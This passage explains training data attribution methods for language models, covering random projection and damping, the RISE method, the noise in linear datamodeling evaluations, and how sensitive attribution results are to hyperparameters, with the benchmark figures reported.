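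The formula above covers plain dot products. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) shows that the usual guarantees don't carry over to scores that use an inverse curvature matrix, because projection also changes the matrix being inverted. With a damping constant $\lambda$, the projection size needed depends on the effective dimension. This is the sum of $\kappa/(\kappa+\lambda)$ over all directions, where $\kappa$ is a direction's curvature, and it roughly counts the directions with a curvature above $\lambda$. For ten directions with a curvature of 100 and 990 with a curvature of 1, the effective dimension is about 505 when $\lambda = 1$ and 15 when $\lambda = 100$. Stronger damping therefore allows a smaller projection, but it also removes more of the correction for curvature.

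Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* that damping also explains why TRAK's scores had become worse when the projection grew beyond a certain size. TRAK did badly with 8,192 dimensions and weak damping, but once they tuned the damping, larger projections gave better results.

### RISE

Another way to reduce projection noise is to compress less of the gradient. Ran and colleagues developed RISE, which uses only the gradient of a language model's output layer. A forward pass produces both factors of that gradient, the prediction error $r$ and the final hidden state $h$, so RISE doesn't need to compute gradients for the rest of the network.

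The prediction error has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, but most entries are tiny. Keeping the entries for the correct token and the 128 tokens the model rated most likely preserved 99.6% of the error's squared length while covering 0.24% of the vocabulary. RISE then compresses $r$ and $h$ separately with CountSketch, which assigns each entry to a random bucket, flips its sign at random and adds up the entries in each bucket. It scales both results to length 1, takes their outer product and sums these products over positions.

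A second channel replaces $r$ with $W^\top r$, where $W$ is the output layer's weight matrix. Tokens with similar embeddings then have similar errors, so synonyms can match. For the query "The cat is sleeping on the blanket", the first channel ranked an advertisement containing "sleepy cat" and "blanket" above "Feline dozing on coverlet", and the second channel reversed the order.

Ran and colleagues expect the variance to be 10 to 15 times lower than TracIn's with the same storage. They assume that the output layer holds about 30% of the gradient's squared length. Restricting the calculation to that layer multiplies both squared lengths in the variance formula by 0.3, which makes the variance about 11 times smaller. Dropping the tiny entries of $r$ accounts for the rest of the expected reduction.

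This calculation leaves out the effect on the signal. The standard deviation of the noise falls to 30% of its previous value, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves only if the output layer contributes more than 30% of the true dot product. Scaling each position to length 1 also gives a token the model predicted almost perfectly as much weight as one it got badly wrong.

Ran and colleagues also derive that the output layer's lead over the average layer grows with the model's depth. They assume that hidden states keep a stable length and that error signals shrink by a constant factor, on average, with each layer they travel back through. They dismiss earlier evidence against the last layer because it came from classifiers, which may not resemble models that generate text.

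RISE was tested on three tasks: finding texts with the planted phrase "Howdy!", separating financial from medical texts, and separating well-written texts from junk. The table gives areas under the precision-recall curve for a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The RapidIn method compresses the full gradient.

| Method | Planted phrase | Finance or medicine | Well-written or junk |
|---|---|---|---|
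| RISE | 0.998 | 0.909 | 0.830 |
| TrackStar | 0.795 | 0.925 | 0.476 |
| RapidIn | 0.475 | 0.881 | 0.854 |

RISE had the best average, although each of the other methods did best on one task. It also needed far less storage. For 5,000 texts and a 1-billion-parameter model, its index took up 61 megabytes, compared with 163 for TrackStar and 1,600 for RapidIn.

These results provide little evidence about cause and effect. Each figure is an average over two versions of the model, one fine-tuned on the texts and one never trained on them. On the planted phrase, RISE's results for the two versions differed by only 0.004. The second version can't have learned anything from the texts, so the test mainly measures how well a method finds texts that resemble the query.

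The task also becomes much harder in a larger collection. When Ran and colleagues added a million web documents, only 5.9% of RISE's top ten results contained the phrase, though this was still better than BM25's 3.0%.

In a practical test, each method selected 5,000 texts from a mixture of 10% well-written texts and 90% junk, and a 1-billion-parameter model then trained on the selection. Well-written texts made up 88% of RISE's selection and 65% of TrackStar's. After training, the model's perplexity on other well-written texts was 2.3 with RISE's selection and 6.6 with TrackStar's. On a science test, however, the model scored 26.6% after training on RISE's selection, compared with 26.9% without this training and 28.3% after training on a random selection.

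### Noise in the yardstick

Even a noise-free attribution method can score poorly if the retrained models used to evaluate it vary too much. For a method with no predictive power, the linear datamodeling score for a single query has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m-1}$ with $m$ subsets, which is 0.33 for ten subsets and 0.10 for a hundred. Averaging over queries reduces this variation less than it would if the queries were independent, because they all use the same retrained models.

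In one experiment in *Traceprop*, this noise made it impossible to tell whether one method was better than another, or whether there was any signal to detect. Nautiyal fine-tuned a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Traceprop had the best linear datamodeling score, 0.070, followed by LogIX, the software version of LoGRA, at 0.065. The noise ceiling, which is the score a perfect method could expect, was estimated at 0.167 with an uncertainty of 0.321. The estimate came from ten subsets, and chance alone would produce about that much uncertainty.

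Nautiyal's explanation is that the pretrained model already had the features it needed and hardly depended on any single review. This is plausible because a small transformer trained from scratch gave much clearer results. Traceprop and LogIX, which both correct for curvature, scored almost the same on it (0.641 and 0.639), and clearly higher than dot products without the correction (0.586 to 0.597).

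Tests with planted or mislabelled data avoid retraining, but simple baselines can be hard to beat. Nautiyal measured how often each method ranked a mislabelled example above a correctly labelled one. Self-influence and gradient length produce the same ranking, so both scored 79.5%. Adding TRAK's correction lowered the score to 78.1%, and the loss alone scored 70.5%. For finding examples with a planted trigger, comparing hidden states worked better than any gradient method, but Nautiyal withheld the exact figures because that test had failed one of its own checks.

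### Choosing the settings

Attribution methods have settings, such as the damping constant, the projection size and the checkpoint. Wang, Deng and colleagues varied these settings for TracIn, TRAK, LoGRA and influence functions, using an MNIST network, a CIFAR-2 network and GPT-2. They evaluated each combination against 50 retrained models.

Most methods were sensitive to at least one setting. For one version of influence functions, raising the damping constant from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the linear datamodeling score. The best settings also differed between tasks. The checkpoint from the fifth epoch was the best on MNIST but a poor choice on CIFAR-2. Later checkpoints sometimes gave worse scores than earlier ones, and Wang, Deng and colleagues could not explain why.

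Comparisons between methods can therefore depend on how carefully researchers tuned each one. Tuning on a noisy metric also inflates results. If ten settings are equally good and each measurement has an independent error of 0.02, the highest-scoring setting will appear about 0.03 better than it is, which is at least as large as many published differences between methods.

Tuning by linear datamodeling score also requires the repeated retraining that attribution is supposed to replace. Wang, Deng and colleagues derived an indicator for choosing the damping constant without retraining, and the values selected with it worked well for several kinds of influence function. The indicator does not apply to TracIn, which has no damping constant, so TracIn users still have to choose checkpoints and a projection size by rule of thumb or by retraining.
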